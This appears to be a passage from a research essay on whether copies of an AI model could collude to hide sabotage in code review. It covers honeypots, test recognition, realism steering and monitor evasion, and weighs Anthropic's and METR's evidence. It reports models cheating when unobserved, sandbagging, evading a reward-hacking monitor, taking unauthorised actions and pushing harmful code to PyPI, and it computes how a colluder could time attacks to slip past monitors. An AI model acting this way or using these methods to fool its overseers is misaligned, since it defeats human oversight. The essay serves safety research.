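| 0.05 | 2% | 60,000 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 3 million |

In the last row, a model that colludes at every opportunity it classifies as real would still have a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

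The penalty is worse if the same scenarios fool the model every time. With *a* at 0.05, a red team that runs 300 scenarios ten times each has only 15 scenarios that fool the model. If no collusion appears in those 15, the results support an upper limit of about 18% on the share of scenarios that allow collusion.

The model may also doubt some real opportunities. If it takes them for real with probability *b*, its rate of collusion over all real opportunities is b × c, which is below

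(b / a) × 3/n.

The penalty disappears when *a* equals *b*, even if both are low, because a model that is equally suspicious of tests and real work behaves the same way in both. The 3/(n × a) limit is the safe choice for a developer that cannot measure *b*.

A careful colluder would also need to be confident that the work is real before acting. Suppose collusion always succeeds in real work and always fails in a test, and the loss is 19 times the gain. By the earlier break-even formula, the model should then collude only when it is more than 95% sure that the situation is real. For such a model, *a* is the share of tests that it is more than 95% sure are real, which could be far smaller than the share it thinks are probably real.

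The assumption that a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test may be too pessimistic. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a honeypot on which Claude models cheat, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. If a colluding model likewise cut its rate to about a fifth in the tests it recognised, 3,000 clean tests at *a* = 0.05 would support a limit of about 0.4% instead of 2%. But the line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it, so the effect seems to be new. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single honeypot, and peralice calls it very tentative.

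### How could a developer measure *a*?

The simplest method is to count how often the model mentions in its reasoning or answer that it might be in a test. This overstates *a*, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Another method is to ask models whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions, chosen from a list of 20 to get the best performance from that model. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6).

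Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on recognition, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it unprompted. They concede that this assumes the model answers honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers have tested. A colluding model would have an obvious reason to pretend it hadn't recognized the test.

An AUROC also has to be converted into *a* and *b*, and even a score well short of perfect can mean a large penalty. Suppose the model's suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for tests and for real work, and the AUROC is 0.89. If the model acts only on the less suspicious half of real opportunities, about 4% of tests look equally safe to it, and 3,000 clean tests support a limit of about 1.2%. If it acts only on the least suspicious tenth, about 0.13% of tests look equally safe, and the limit rises to about 8%. The same number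 of clean tests therefore provides weaker evidence when the model is more selective. However, the benchmark contains many exam-style questions that no user would ask, and a well-made honeypot should be harder to recognise than those.

The developer can also look inside the model. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic sampled the model's internal activity at 300 points in each transcript and analyzed it with a set of probes and a natural language autoencoder, which translates internal activity into sentences that a grader can search for signs of test recognition. Anthropic also counted how often the model spontaneously mentioned being tested, and asked it after each conversation how likely it was that the conversation had been a test.

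All four measures rose as scenarios looked more suspicious, which suggests that each picks up something real. But they agreed only weakly with each other, perhaps because there are several kinds of test recognition or because the measures are noisy. A cautious developer should calculate the limit using the lowest *a* that any credible measure gives.

### How well do current models recognise tests?

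In 2024, Claude 3 Opus remarked during a retrieval task that somebody might have inserted a sentence to see whether it was paying attention. Li and colleagues credit the first systematic measurement of how well models distinguish tests from real use to Needham and colleagues, who in 2025 tested nine frontier models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a simple probe of a model's internal activity could also make this distinction, although nobody had trained the model to make it. Its results also suggested that models can easily recognize deception tests as artificial.

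By October 2025, Anthropic had withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said the model had often stated that it was being tested, so the company did not trust its behaviour to be representative.

The most direct comparison with real work so far is a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that they compared six models' reasoning in a test of whether models respect warnings with their reasoning in roughly matching sessions from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Depending on the model, mentions of being in a test appeared in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real sessions. If those mentions were sincere, *a* was at most 16–43%. At those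 values, 3,000 clean tests would support a limit of 0.2–0.6% at best, above the developer's 0.1%.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview are lower, partly because it counted single turns instead of whole runs. After removing scenarios that openly mentioned testing, Anthropic found clear signs that the model recognized a test in 7.6% of turns in its audit and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In most of the clear cases, the model did not mention that it recognized a test. In 465 real coding sessions, only 7 of about 2,700 turns showed any sign of recognition. The audit average may understate how often a model would recognize a collusion honeypot, because recognition was especially common in scenarios where an agent discovered something unethical or dangerous during a task that seemed harmless. A reviewer copy that finds sabotage in a routine change is in the same position.

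Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they guessed the purpose correctly, but in 22.8% of those where they thought the test measured resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warnings as a trick. Similarly, a reviewer copy might pass a sabotaged change because it believes the developer is testing for false alarms. Anthropic has also seen Mythos 5.1 decide that a setting was fake, recognise an opening for an unauthorised action, and take it.

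A failed honeypot is therefore weaker evidence of collusion than it looks, but it is still a bad sign. A model that approves harmful changes whenever it thinks nothing is at stake will also approve some real ones that it mistakes for tests.

### Does recognition rise steadily with scale?

The evidence that models are getting steadily better at detecting tests is fairly strong. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that its models detect tests better with each generation because they notice inconsistent tool results and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction. In *EvalDetectBench*, the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored highest among their company's models. Work from 2025 that Li and colleagues cite found that test detection rose predictably with model size in four families of open models. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported that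 the model mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models did, though with only modest effects on its behaviour.

Recognising a test also appears to affect the behaviour of the latest Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the share of audit transcripts in which a judge, using readouts of the model's internal activity, concluded that test recognition had shaped a concrete choice. The share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether those choices were better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can use the 43% to correct a test result.

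Other results fit a steady rise less well. Anthropic found no dramatic increase in Mythos 5 over earlier models, and found that Mythos 5.1 mentioned testing about as often as its predecessors. The four open models in *EvalDetectBench* all scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Recognition also extends beyond models from the leading American labs. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signs of recognition in all six models it examined.

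A smaller model can also be more sensitive to being watched than a larger one. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which researchers gave ten models a rule to follow and told them either that their answers might be monitored or that they would not be. Compliance differed between the two conditions by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had the largest gap, more than double that of the much larger Mistral Large.

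Some of the apparent trend may come from how recognition was measured. Using the same questions for every model can understate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08, which is more than the 0.05 rise (from 0.78 to 0.83) across three OpenAI models. Li and colleagues avoided this by choosing questions separately for each model, but many earlier comparisons did not. Recognition has probably risen overall, but a developer still needs a new estimate of *a* for each new model and each set of honeypots.

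### Building tests from real sessions

The most direct remedy is to build the honeypot from real work, so that *a* comes close to *b*. The developer would take a real queue of code changes, with its history and discussion, and replace one change with a planted one.

Building tests from real sessions helps, but it does not remove the problem. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared three kinds of audit scenario: ones built from real coding sessions, invented ones that ran in a real coding environment, and fully simulated ones. The model was least suspicious of those built from real sessions. It reacted to them much as it did to real work according to the probes, but it was still markedly more suspicious of them according to the language autoencoder and the follow-up question.

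Small inconsistencies in simulated tool results can reveal such tests, as OpenAI found even with simulations based on real conversations. Earlier parts of the conversation can also distort the measurement, because another model wrote them. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the last messages in real conversations. The identity of the original model still explained 8.4–11.3% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed, with no clear decline as the models rewrote more. A code-review honeypot should have less of both problems, because the reviewer copy can reach a verdict without simulated tools and a copy of the same model wrote the planted change.

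Planted sabotage can seem strange even in a realistic setting, which may lead the reviewer copy to suspect a test. If real sabotage by a copy would seem just as strange, the reviewer would suspect a test there too, and *b* would fall along with *a*. Anthropic raises this possibility but cannot check it, because it has no reliable source of real transcripts with comparably high stakes.

A realistic test can also lack the condition that triggers the behaviour. In an exercise Anthropic reported in April 2026, researchers trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's audit did not detect the sabotage, although its monitoring did. Two copies might similarly collude only after building up a plan in shared notes, and honeypots that start each review with empty notes would never detect this.

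If the reviewer copy flags every planted change in a large set of such tests, the developer can apply whatever penalty the measured *a* requires and then claim a low rate of collusion for work that resembles the sessions the developer used. The claim does not cover new tools, longer-lived memory or emergencies absent from those sessions.

### Watching actual use

Data from real use avoids the penalty entirely, because it contains no test for the model to recognise. In its risk report for Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mainly on monitored internal use to address test recognition. It acknowledged that this data may be less varied and less adversarial than tests, and so may miss behaviour that appears only in strange or extreme situations.

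For collusion, the main problem is a shortage of known opportunities. Suppose the reviewer copy handles 100,000 changes and the author copy deliberately sabotages 1 in 1,000 of them. Even if the copies collude on none of those 100 changes, the result supports an upper limit of only about 3% on the collusion rate. The developer would also have to know which 100 changes were sabotage. If it relies on the reviewer copy to find them, the count will miss any that the copies hid together. If the author copy never sabotages anything, that is reassuring about the author copy, but the reviewer copy remains untested because it had no opportunity to collude.

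The developer can create opportunities to collude by planting changes in the live queue, with a person ready to remove them before they take effect. Everything around the change is then genuine, so the model can recognize the test only from the change itself. A long run of correct flags would be some of the best evidence available about how the reviewer copy behaves in its actual job. The developer still has to choose the planted changes well, and it cannot plant any that would cause real harm if they weren't removed in time.

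### Suppressing the signs of recognition

Researchers can try to make the model less able to notice that it is being tested, rather than making the test more convincing. They give the model pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they involve testing or observation, and subtract its internal activity on one from its activity on the other. The difference is a direction that roughly represents recognition of a test. During the honeypot, they push the model's activity in the opposite direction. Anthropic calls this realism steering. It cites a 2025 paper by Hua and colleagues as support for the general method, but says nobody has shown that it works in Anthropic's own settings.

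On an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed three such directions in turn, for awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when unobserved. Each time, the model mentioned testing less and misbehaved moderately more, but it still misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The largest increase was in cooperating with people who wanted to misuse the model. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

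Steering can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to tests, so Anthropic compares these directions with meaningless ones, such as the difference between a train arriving and leaving. On Mythos 5, which Anthropic steered more gently in 200 scenarios, only the direction for behaving differently when unobserved had a clear effect, and the other two were not consistently distinguishable from the meaningless ones. One of those two may also simply make the model friendlier, and a friendlier reviewer might pass more changes without colluding.

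In the Mythos 5 transcripts that changed most, the model's reasoning often identified a problem, but the model went ahead anyway or left the problem out of its answer. Anthropic suggests that test recognition may contribute more to acting on a concern than to noticing it. A reviewer copy that notices sabotage but approves it would fit this pattern. A developer could therefore run each honeypot with and without steering and look for code changes that the reviewer copy flags only when it is free to suspect a test.

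If the steered reviewer copy still flags everything, the developer has some evidence that the copy's good behaviour does not depend on spotting the test. But steering may have stopped the model from mentioning its suspicion without removing it. Anthropic has no direct evidence that steering would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes the situation is real. It also did not use steering in its most realistic coding tests of Mythos Preview, where the combination of realism and steering might have worked best.

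A developer could look for that evidence by training a pair of copies to pass each other's forbidden changes only when they believe the work is real. It would confirm that ordinary honeypots miss the pair, then check whether steering exposes the behaviour. If steering exposed many such pairs, trained in different ways, a clean result on the untouched model would be much stronger evidence. If it exposed only some of them, the developer could use that share as a rough value of *a* in the formula.

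## What evidence have AI developers offered, and how strong is it?

Claude models grade much of the training and testing of new Claude models. If the graders cooperated with the model they were grading, they could hide signs that it had a dangerous goal, and Anthropic's test scores would mean little. Anthropic calls such cooperation unlikely in its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, under the heading "Limited opportunity for collusion". Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, has a section with the same title. In April, Anthropic repeated most of the argument for Claude Mythos Preview.

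| | Claude Opus 4.6, February | Claude Mythos Preview, April |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts by hand | Tens of hours | Tens of hours |
| Honeypots in which the model monitors a copy of itself | Several small sets, graded mostly by Claude Opus 4.5 | Several small sets, graded mostly by Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Test for favouring its own work | Effectively no bias | Not part of the argument |
| Conclusion | Collusion is unlikely | Collusion is unlikely |

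OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published no well-known counterpart, though either may have discussed collusion between copies in a less prominent document. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closest to a comparison across companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and described how they monitored them. The report covers misbehaviour in general by AI agents inside these companies. A safety-case sketch from February 2026 also addresses copies that oversee copies.

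Anthropic's conclusion is weaker than a claim that copies cannot collude, and narrower than the claim in the code-review example. It concerns graders that "systematically cooperate" to hide a consistent dangerous goal. A reviewer copy that knowingly passed 1 harmful change in 500 would break the developer's limit without cooperating systematically.

The evidence also poorly matches the claim it is meant to support. Anthropic uses it to argue that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be *capable* of hiding dangerous goals from the company's tests, but nobody tested whether the copies could collude if they tried. The honeypots and the favouritism test are evidence that copies would not collude, and reading transcripts is evidence that people would notice if they did.

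### What can people learn by reading transcripts?

Anthropic's researchers read transcripts, concentrating on the most important settings, such as monitoring reinforcement learning and scoring the automated audit. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches and other methods that did not depend on the graders' scores. A colluding grader would give its partner's worst transcripts a clean score, so researchers who read only flagged transcripts would miss them. Anthropic reports that its researchers found few important misses by the graders and no warning signs of deliberate tampering.

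This is the best of the three kinds of evidence, because it doesn't depend on another model's honesty. Its strength is hard to quantify without knowing how many transcripts the researchers read. Suppose they read 600 and chose 200 of them independently of the scores. If none of the 200 shows tampering, the 3/n rule limits tampering to 1.5% of transcripts. But a grader can hide misbehaviour only in transcripts that contain some. If 1 transcript in 50 does, the sample includes four opportunities to collude, and four clean results rule out only the possibility that the grader colludes in more than about 53% of such cases. Text searches for suspicious words would raise the number of opportunities, perhaps by a lot.

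This evidence makes it hard to believe that the graders hide everything, which is roughly what Anthropic concludes. It could not support a limit of 1 in 1,000. Some of the misses the researchers found could also have been deliberate.

Coverage was also uneven, as the researchers read only a handful of transcripts from SHADE-Arena, the test of hidden side tasks. A monitor colluding there to make the model look harmless would have to raise its suspicion scores rather than lower them, so that the model appeared bad at hiding.

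Testing a monitor on planted cases can show how often it misses bad behavior, which reading transcripts cannot. In April, Anthropic ran a main part of its training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without properly doing the task. The monitor flagged about 90% of the examples often enough for them to count as a severe problem. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts that the monitor reliably caught. A single rewrite lowered the detection rate by 1–60%, but never enough to escape the severe rating. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the examples escaped it. These results show how well the monitor detects reward hacking when a model is trying to evade it, but developers would need a separate test for a monitor that cooperates with the model.

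### How much do the honeypots and the favouritism test add?

In the honeypots, the model acts as a monitor and sees another instance of itself behaving badly. Neither Opus 4.6 nor Mythos Preview did anything concerning. Anthropic describes the samples as small. With 20 samples, for example, the results would support an upper limit of 14% on the rate of collusion. If the model believed that only one in five scenarios was real work, the limit would rise to about 70%.

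The automated audit that produced these scenarios also misses some behaviours. In an earlier exercise, Anthropic instructed versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 to behave oddly, and the audit identified the behaviour in 7 cases out of 10 without human help. One of the three it missed was a model that quietly did poor research, which could be mistaken for ordinary weakness.

Using Opus 4.5 to grade the results was sensible because it is not a copy of Opus 4.6, but the two models are closely related. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic argues that they are so similar in training and abilities that Opus 4.5's good record counts in Opus 4.6's favour. The more similar they are, the less independent Opus 4.5 is as a grader. METR, which saw unpublished information about the differences, thought they might be too large for Opus 4.5's record to give strong reassurance. If METR is right, Opus 4.5 was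 a more independent grader than it first appears, but Anthropic's argument from its record is weaker.

In the favouritism test, models graded several answers, knowing which were their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 modestly favoured its own work when quality was a matter of judgement, while Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed effectively no bias. Because the test could detect bias in Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6's result is decent evidence that it is not habitually lenient towards itself.

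The self-grading result is poor evidence about collusion, and Anthropic calls it less direct. A copy willing to hide sabotage would have no need to overrate ordinary answers, and it would have an obvious reason to look impartial when it had just been told it was grading itself. The result also doesn't carry over to newer models, since Anthropic found a slight bias in Mythos 5.1 in September.

#### Independent failures

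The April report contains another argument for letting Claude models supervise each other. Anthropic points out that models that misbehave only in rare situations can still help audit other agents, provided that their failures are independent.

An author copy and a reviewer copy may not meet that condition, because the reviewer copy reads what the author copy wrote. If unusual text makes the author copy misbehave and ends up in its code or notes, it may make the reviewer copy misbehave too. A developer could test this by giving an author copy such text and checking how often the reviewer copy's behaviour changes.

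### What did METR conclude?

METR reviewed an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR agreed that the overall risk of catastrophe from the model's misbehaviour was very low but not negligible. It also agreed with three of Anthropic's four general claims, but it was "uncertain" about the one that contains the collusion argument, because it was not convinced that the evidence as a whole strongly supported that claim.

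METR's main objection was that it expected models to recognise the honeypots as artificial, a problem known as evaluation awareness. It considered the results not very informative unless Anthropic also measured how often this happened and how it affected the models' behaviour.

METR also listed misbehaviour that made it doubt how much the tests had caught. While measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and 5 in which Opus 4.5 did, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. None of this was collusion, but if the tests miss fairly open misbehaviour, they could also miss misbehaviour that two copies are hiding.

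Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 completed 18% of SHADE-Arena's side tasks unnoticed when the monitor could read its reasoning. It later told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the true figure was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that score but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

METR said it was more confident in its overall conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is weaker support for the collusion argument than for the overall conclusion, because customers are badly placed to notice whether Claude graders cover for other Claude models inside Anthropic's own training and testing.

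The review was not fully independent, because Anthropic could veto its publication. METR reports that the only change was to reword one minor point, and that nothing important to its conclusions was lost.

#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of METR's review. METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. Two of the minor objections concerned the argument that a complex plan could not spread unnoticed to many copies. METR kept its objection to the honeypots. In April, Anthropic conceded that its honeypots for Mythos Preview were "likely not particularly realistic".

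Other changes in April matched METR's advice. METR had recommended monitoring close to 100% of the company's use of its coding tool. In February, the monitoring covered at least 10% of most users' prompts, and by April it covered the majority of prompts from the most common agent tools. METR had also recommended attacking the company's review processes to find their weaknesses, and a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system. The April stealth tests still lacked the fine-tuning that METR had asked for.

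The monitoring results are mixed. A version of the monitor that reasons before it answers flagged 97% of SHADE-Arena attempts in which the model also reasoned at length, but almost none of the transcripts that used the best human-devised strategy. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to exploit the system's main weaknesses competently, partly because the model did not name them when asked to guess. This failure to name them is weak reassurance, since a model that intended to exploit a weakness would have good reason not to mention it.

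METR advised using several different models for important code reviews, ideally with people checking their judgements, and expected this to reduce both collusion and shared mistakes. The developer would then depend less on showing that copies cannot collude, but would still have to test whether the reviewing models understand signals from the model that wrote the code. In the word game, Gemini 3.1 Pro often understood signals from other companies' models.

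### Why does so much depend on covert capability?

In 2025, Anthropic came closer to a "cannot" claim about Claude Opus 4. According to METR (2025), Anthropic argued that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when asked to. The equivalent claim in the August 2026 Risk Report is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

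The August report covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic calls Model 2 and has no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses both models heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, where one copy might review another's work.

thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the August argument claim by claim. Anthropic divides the risk into several kinds of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. For each kind it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the company's safeguards would fail to prevent. Much of the argument for low numbers is that Anthropic has looked for severe misalignment and not found it.

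That argument only works if the models are bad at hiding. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and months of testing and use turn up nothing. The chance falls to about 0.6% if such a model would have given itself away 95% of the time, but only to 9.1% if it could hide well and would have given itself away 10% of the time. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities, and says it is concerned about being wrong on this point.

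The same goes for collusion, since a clean record means much only if the copies would have left signs of a plot.

Anthropic supports the claim with tests in which models do poorly at reasoning without visible output, keeping secrets, disguising their actions and choosing the right moment to act. thezvi objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise these tests and fail them on purpose. Readouts of the models' internal activity give some reassurance that this isn't happening, and thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now.

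Two discoveries in 2026 make it harder to treat a lack of reported incidents as evidence that none occurred. In one set of Anthropic's tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. As thezvi points out, Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. The models did not need any ability to act covertly to go unnoticed until then.

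One of these incidents also shows how a model's written reasoning can mislead readers. Mythos 5 worked hard to get harmful code onto PyPI, a public site where Python programmers share and download software, and repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that the environment contained clear evidence of the real internet, and that the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make the situation clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

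#### Would a plot give the monitors more than one chance?

In April, Anthropic argued that if Mythos Preview attacked at all, it would probably do so several times. Repeated attacks would make up for a monitor that misses some. Assume that the model has *n* good opportunities and decides on each one independently. To maximise its chance of attacking exactly once, it should act on each with probability 1/n. Then

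P(exactly one attack) = (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹,

which approaches 37% as *n* grows. Anthropic points out that the model is therefore more likely than not, at 63%, to attack either never or at least twice.

But about 37 of those 63 percentage points come from cases in which the model never attacks. Of the cases with at least one attack, 58% have exactly one. A model that attacked less often would be even less likely to attack more than once. Anthropic is right that a model would struggle to hit the ideal rate, but a rate that is too low makes the monitor's job harder.

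### Why can five clean tests count for little more than one?

Several kinds of clean evidence seem much stronger than one. How much stronger depends on whether they could all fail for the same reason.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the copies have the ability to collude. The developer runs five tests, each of which would miss the ability a third of the time, and all five come back clean. Assume that copies without the ability always produce a clean result. If the tests fail independently, copies with the ability pass all five with probability (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%. Then

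P(able | five clean tests) = 0.1 × (1/3)⁵ / [0.1 × (1/3)⁵ + 0.9] ≈ 0.05%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that copies with the ability would sandbag on every test. Their chance of passing all five becomes

0.2 + 0.8 × (1/3)⁵ ≈ 20.3%,

and the same calculation gives

P(able | five clean tests) = 0.1 × 0.203 / (0.1 × 0.203 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%.

This is about 48 times higher than before, with exactly the same test results.

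| Clean tests | Chance of the ability if tests fail independently | Chance of the ability with a 20% risk of sandbagging on all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 2.2% |

With the risk of sandbagging, the first test accounts for most of the reduction in the chance, and no number of further tests of this kind can bring it below about 2.17%. The developer would gain much more by reducing the shared risk than by adding tests. Lowering that risk from 20% to 5% would bring the chance after five tests down to about 0.6%.

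Some of Anthropic's tests share weaknesses. A model that recognises tests could look good in both the honeypots and the favouritism test, and one that hides its abilities could score badly on every test of covert capability. Reading randomly chosen transcripts from training and ordinary use has different weaknesses, so a few more hours of it would probably add more evidence than another set of simulated honeypots.

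## How long does the claim hold as models improve?

All of this evidence is about particular models at particular times, and it can go out of date quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "very low". By August it had raised the rating to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

Buhl and colleagues predicted in 2024 that developers would start with inability arguments, because methods for testing dangerous abilities already existed, but that these arguments would be temporary. If models keep improving, they will eventually cross any threshold that such an argument relies on. The developer will then have to show that its safeguards work, or that the model will not use its abilities to do harm. Methods for showing either were much less developed, and developers will need them just when their models have become more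 dangerous. A developer that claims its AI copies cannot collude therefore needs a rough idea of when that claim will fail, and should be working on a replacement argument before then.

### Which evidence goes out of date?

A limit built into the format of a message, such as restricting the reviewer copy's verdict to one bit, doesn't weaken as models improve. Most of the other evidence depends on a model having failed at something, and a better model may succeed.

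A model that programs better knows more good ways to write the same function, so an author copy has more choices in which to hide a mark. The isolation argument also weakens if the model can work out more without writing anything down, because each copy can then reconstruct more of a plan alone and needs to receive less of it from others. Red-team results become weaker evidence if the model improves and the team does not, because their value depends on the team's skill relative to the model's. Clean trials are evidence only about the model tested, so they don't carry over to a new one.

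Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and how its developer uses and oversees it, may not help copies hide a signal, but it helps them judge when to use one. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's concern that models may understand both their tests and their monitoring better than researchers believe. If the old model mistook a fifth of honeypots for real work and the new one mistakes only a twentieth, the same number of clean tests supports an upper limit on the rate of collusion that is four times as high.

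### What if later copies have read about the tests?

Models can also get better at colluding without becoming more capable in general. Developers train new models on large amounts of public text, which can include papers about collusion, transcripts of experiments and news about incidents. Test material can end up in the training data even when the developer does not want it there, as Anthropic believes happened with a mathematics competition it used to test Claude Opus 4.6.

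A later copy trained on text about a honeypot may recognise it. Its training data may also describe a way to coordinate, and it can predict that other copies were trained on the same description. Suppose two copies separately choose a mark from a long list, and each chooses the most popular mark 5% of the time. Both choose it 0.25% of the time. If a widely discussed paper then describes one mark, and each copy in the next generation chooses that mark half the time, two copies will both choose it 25% of the time. That is a hundredfold increase, although the copies may be no better at reasoning about each other.

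This could also weaken the case for using another company's model as the reviewer. Models from different companies behave differently, but they were probably trained on many of the same papers.

Schroeder de Witt argues that overseers may have to govern what becomes common knowledge among agents, as well as who can talk to whom, but concedes that it is unclear how they could do this. One partial remedy is to keep the tests private. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, administers its AILuminate test privately and keeps reserve sets of prompts for rotation. Researchers at Google DeepMind note that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. Private testing protects the questions, but not the general idea of the test or any coordination scheme already published.

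Outsiders can't check a safety case if the tests are secret. Publishing a collusion scheme also lets overseers search for it, so the scheme is then useful to copies only if it remains hard to detect.

A developer could measure how much training documents influence the conventions that copies use to coordinate. It could invent a harmless convention, such as a way of ordering function names, and describe it in a small share of a model's training documents. It would then ask separate copies to coordinate and compare how often they chose that convention with how often copies of a model trained without those documents did.

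### Does capability favour colluders or overseers?

Schroeder de Witt argues that the abilities that make agents useful also make them better at colluding. Using tools helps them build covert channels, planning and understanding others help them coordinate, and programming skill helps them hide the result in code. Developers will not give up these abilities, because customers pay for them.

Schroeder de Witt accepts that better models help both overseers and agents, but he thinks overseers mostly get better at limiting information, while agents get better at doing harm with whatever still gets through. A better monitor should interpret messages more accurately, but agents can respond by disguising them. They can respond to impersonation by authenticating each other. If overseers reduce a channel's capacity, agents can use what remains to send the most damaging fact.

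This argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how fast either side improves. It is most convincing about capacity limits, since a mark of about ten bits may be enough to get a harmful change through review. It is less convincing about a developer overseeing its own model, because part of it assumes an outside observer who cannot rerun the training that gave the agents their conventions. A developer has the weights, the training data and as many copies as it wants to run. A model that is better at predicting its copies should also be better at telling the developer how they would mark a change, provided it is honest.

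Experiments could settle part of the dispute. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test in which one model monitored another for signs that it was pursuing a second task alongside its assigned one. The monitor's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. If a developer upgrades the agent and the monitor together, their relative strength stays about the same. The main question is then whether hiding a second task or detecting it is easier for two equally strong models as both improve. METR has been working towards an answer, and one aim in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) was to establish scaling laws for automated monitors, which are formulas for how their effectiveness changes as models grow.

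Overseers may not benefit fully from a better model if it is also the model they suspect. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues with activation oracles, which are models trained to explain another model's internal activity. The researchers gave one model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, then built an oracle from each. Each oracle tended to miss its own fixation but caught the other one. The same pattern appeared with 20 models that had secret words. A developer that builds its best detector from the model under suspicion may therefore give the detector the same blind spot. If the developer instead uses an older model that it trusts more, the gap in ability between the detector and the suspected model grows with every new release.

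Another reply to Schroeder de Witt is that progress is uneven. In the word game, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than the smaller V4 Flash once both had to be subtle, though mainly because it ran out of tokens. But uneven progress can also hide a dangerous improvement. thezvi compares two results for Model 2, the unreleased model in Anthropic's August report. On Anthropic's general capabilities index, it was 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. On a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. A developer that watched only the general index would have missed most of that jump, and could also miss a jump in the ability to collude.

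### Turning a safety margin into an expiry date

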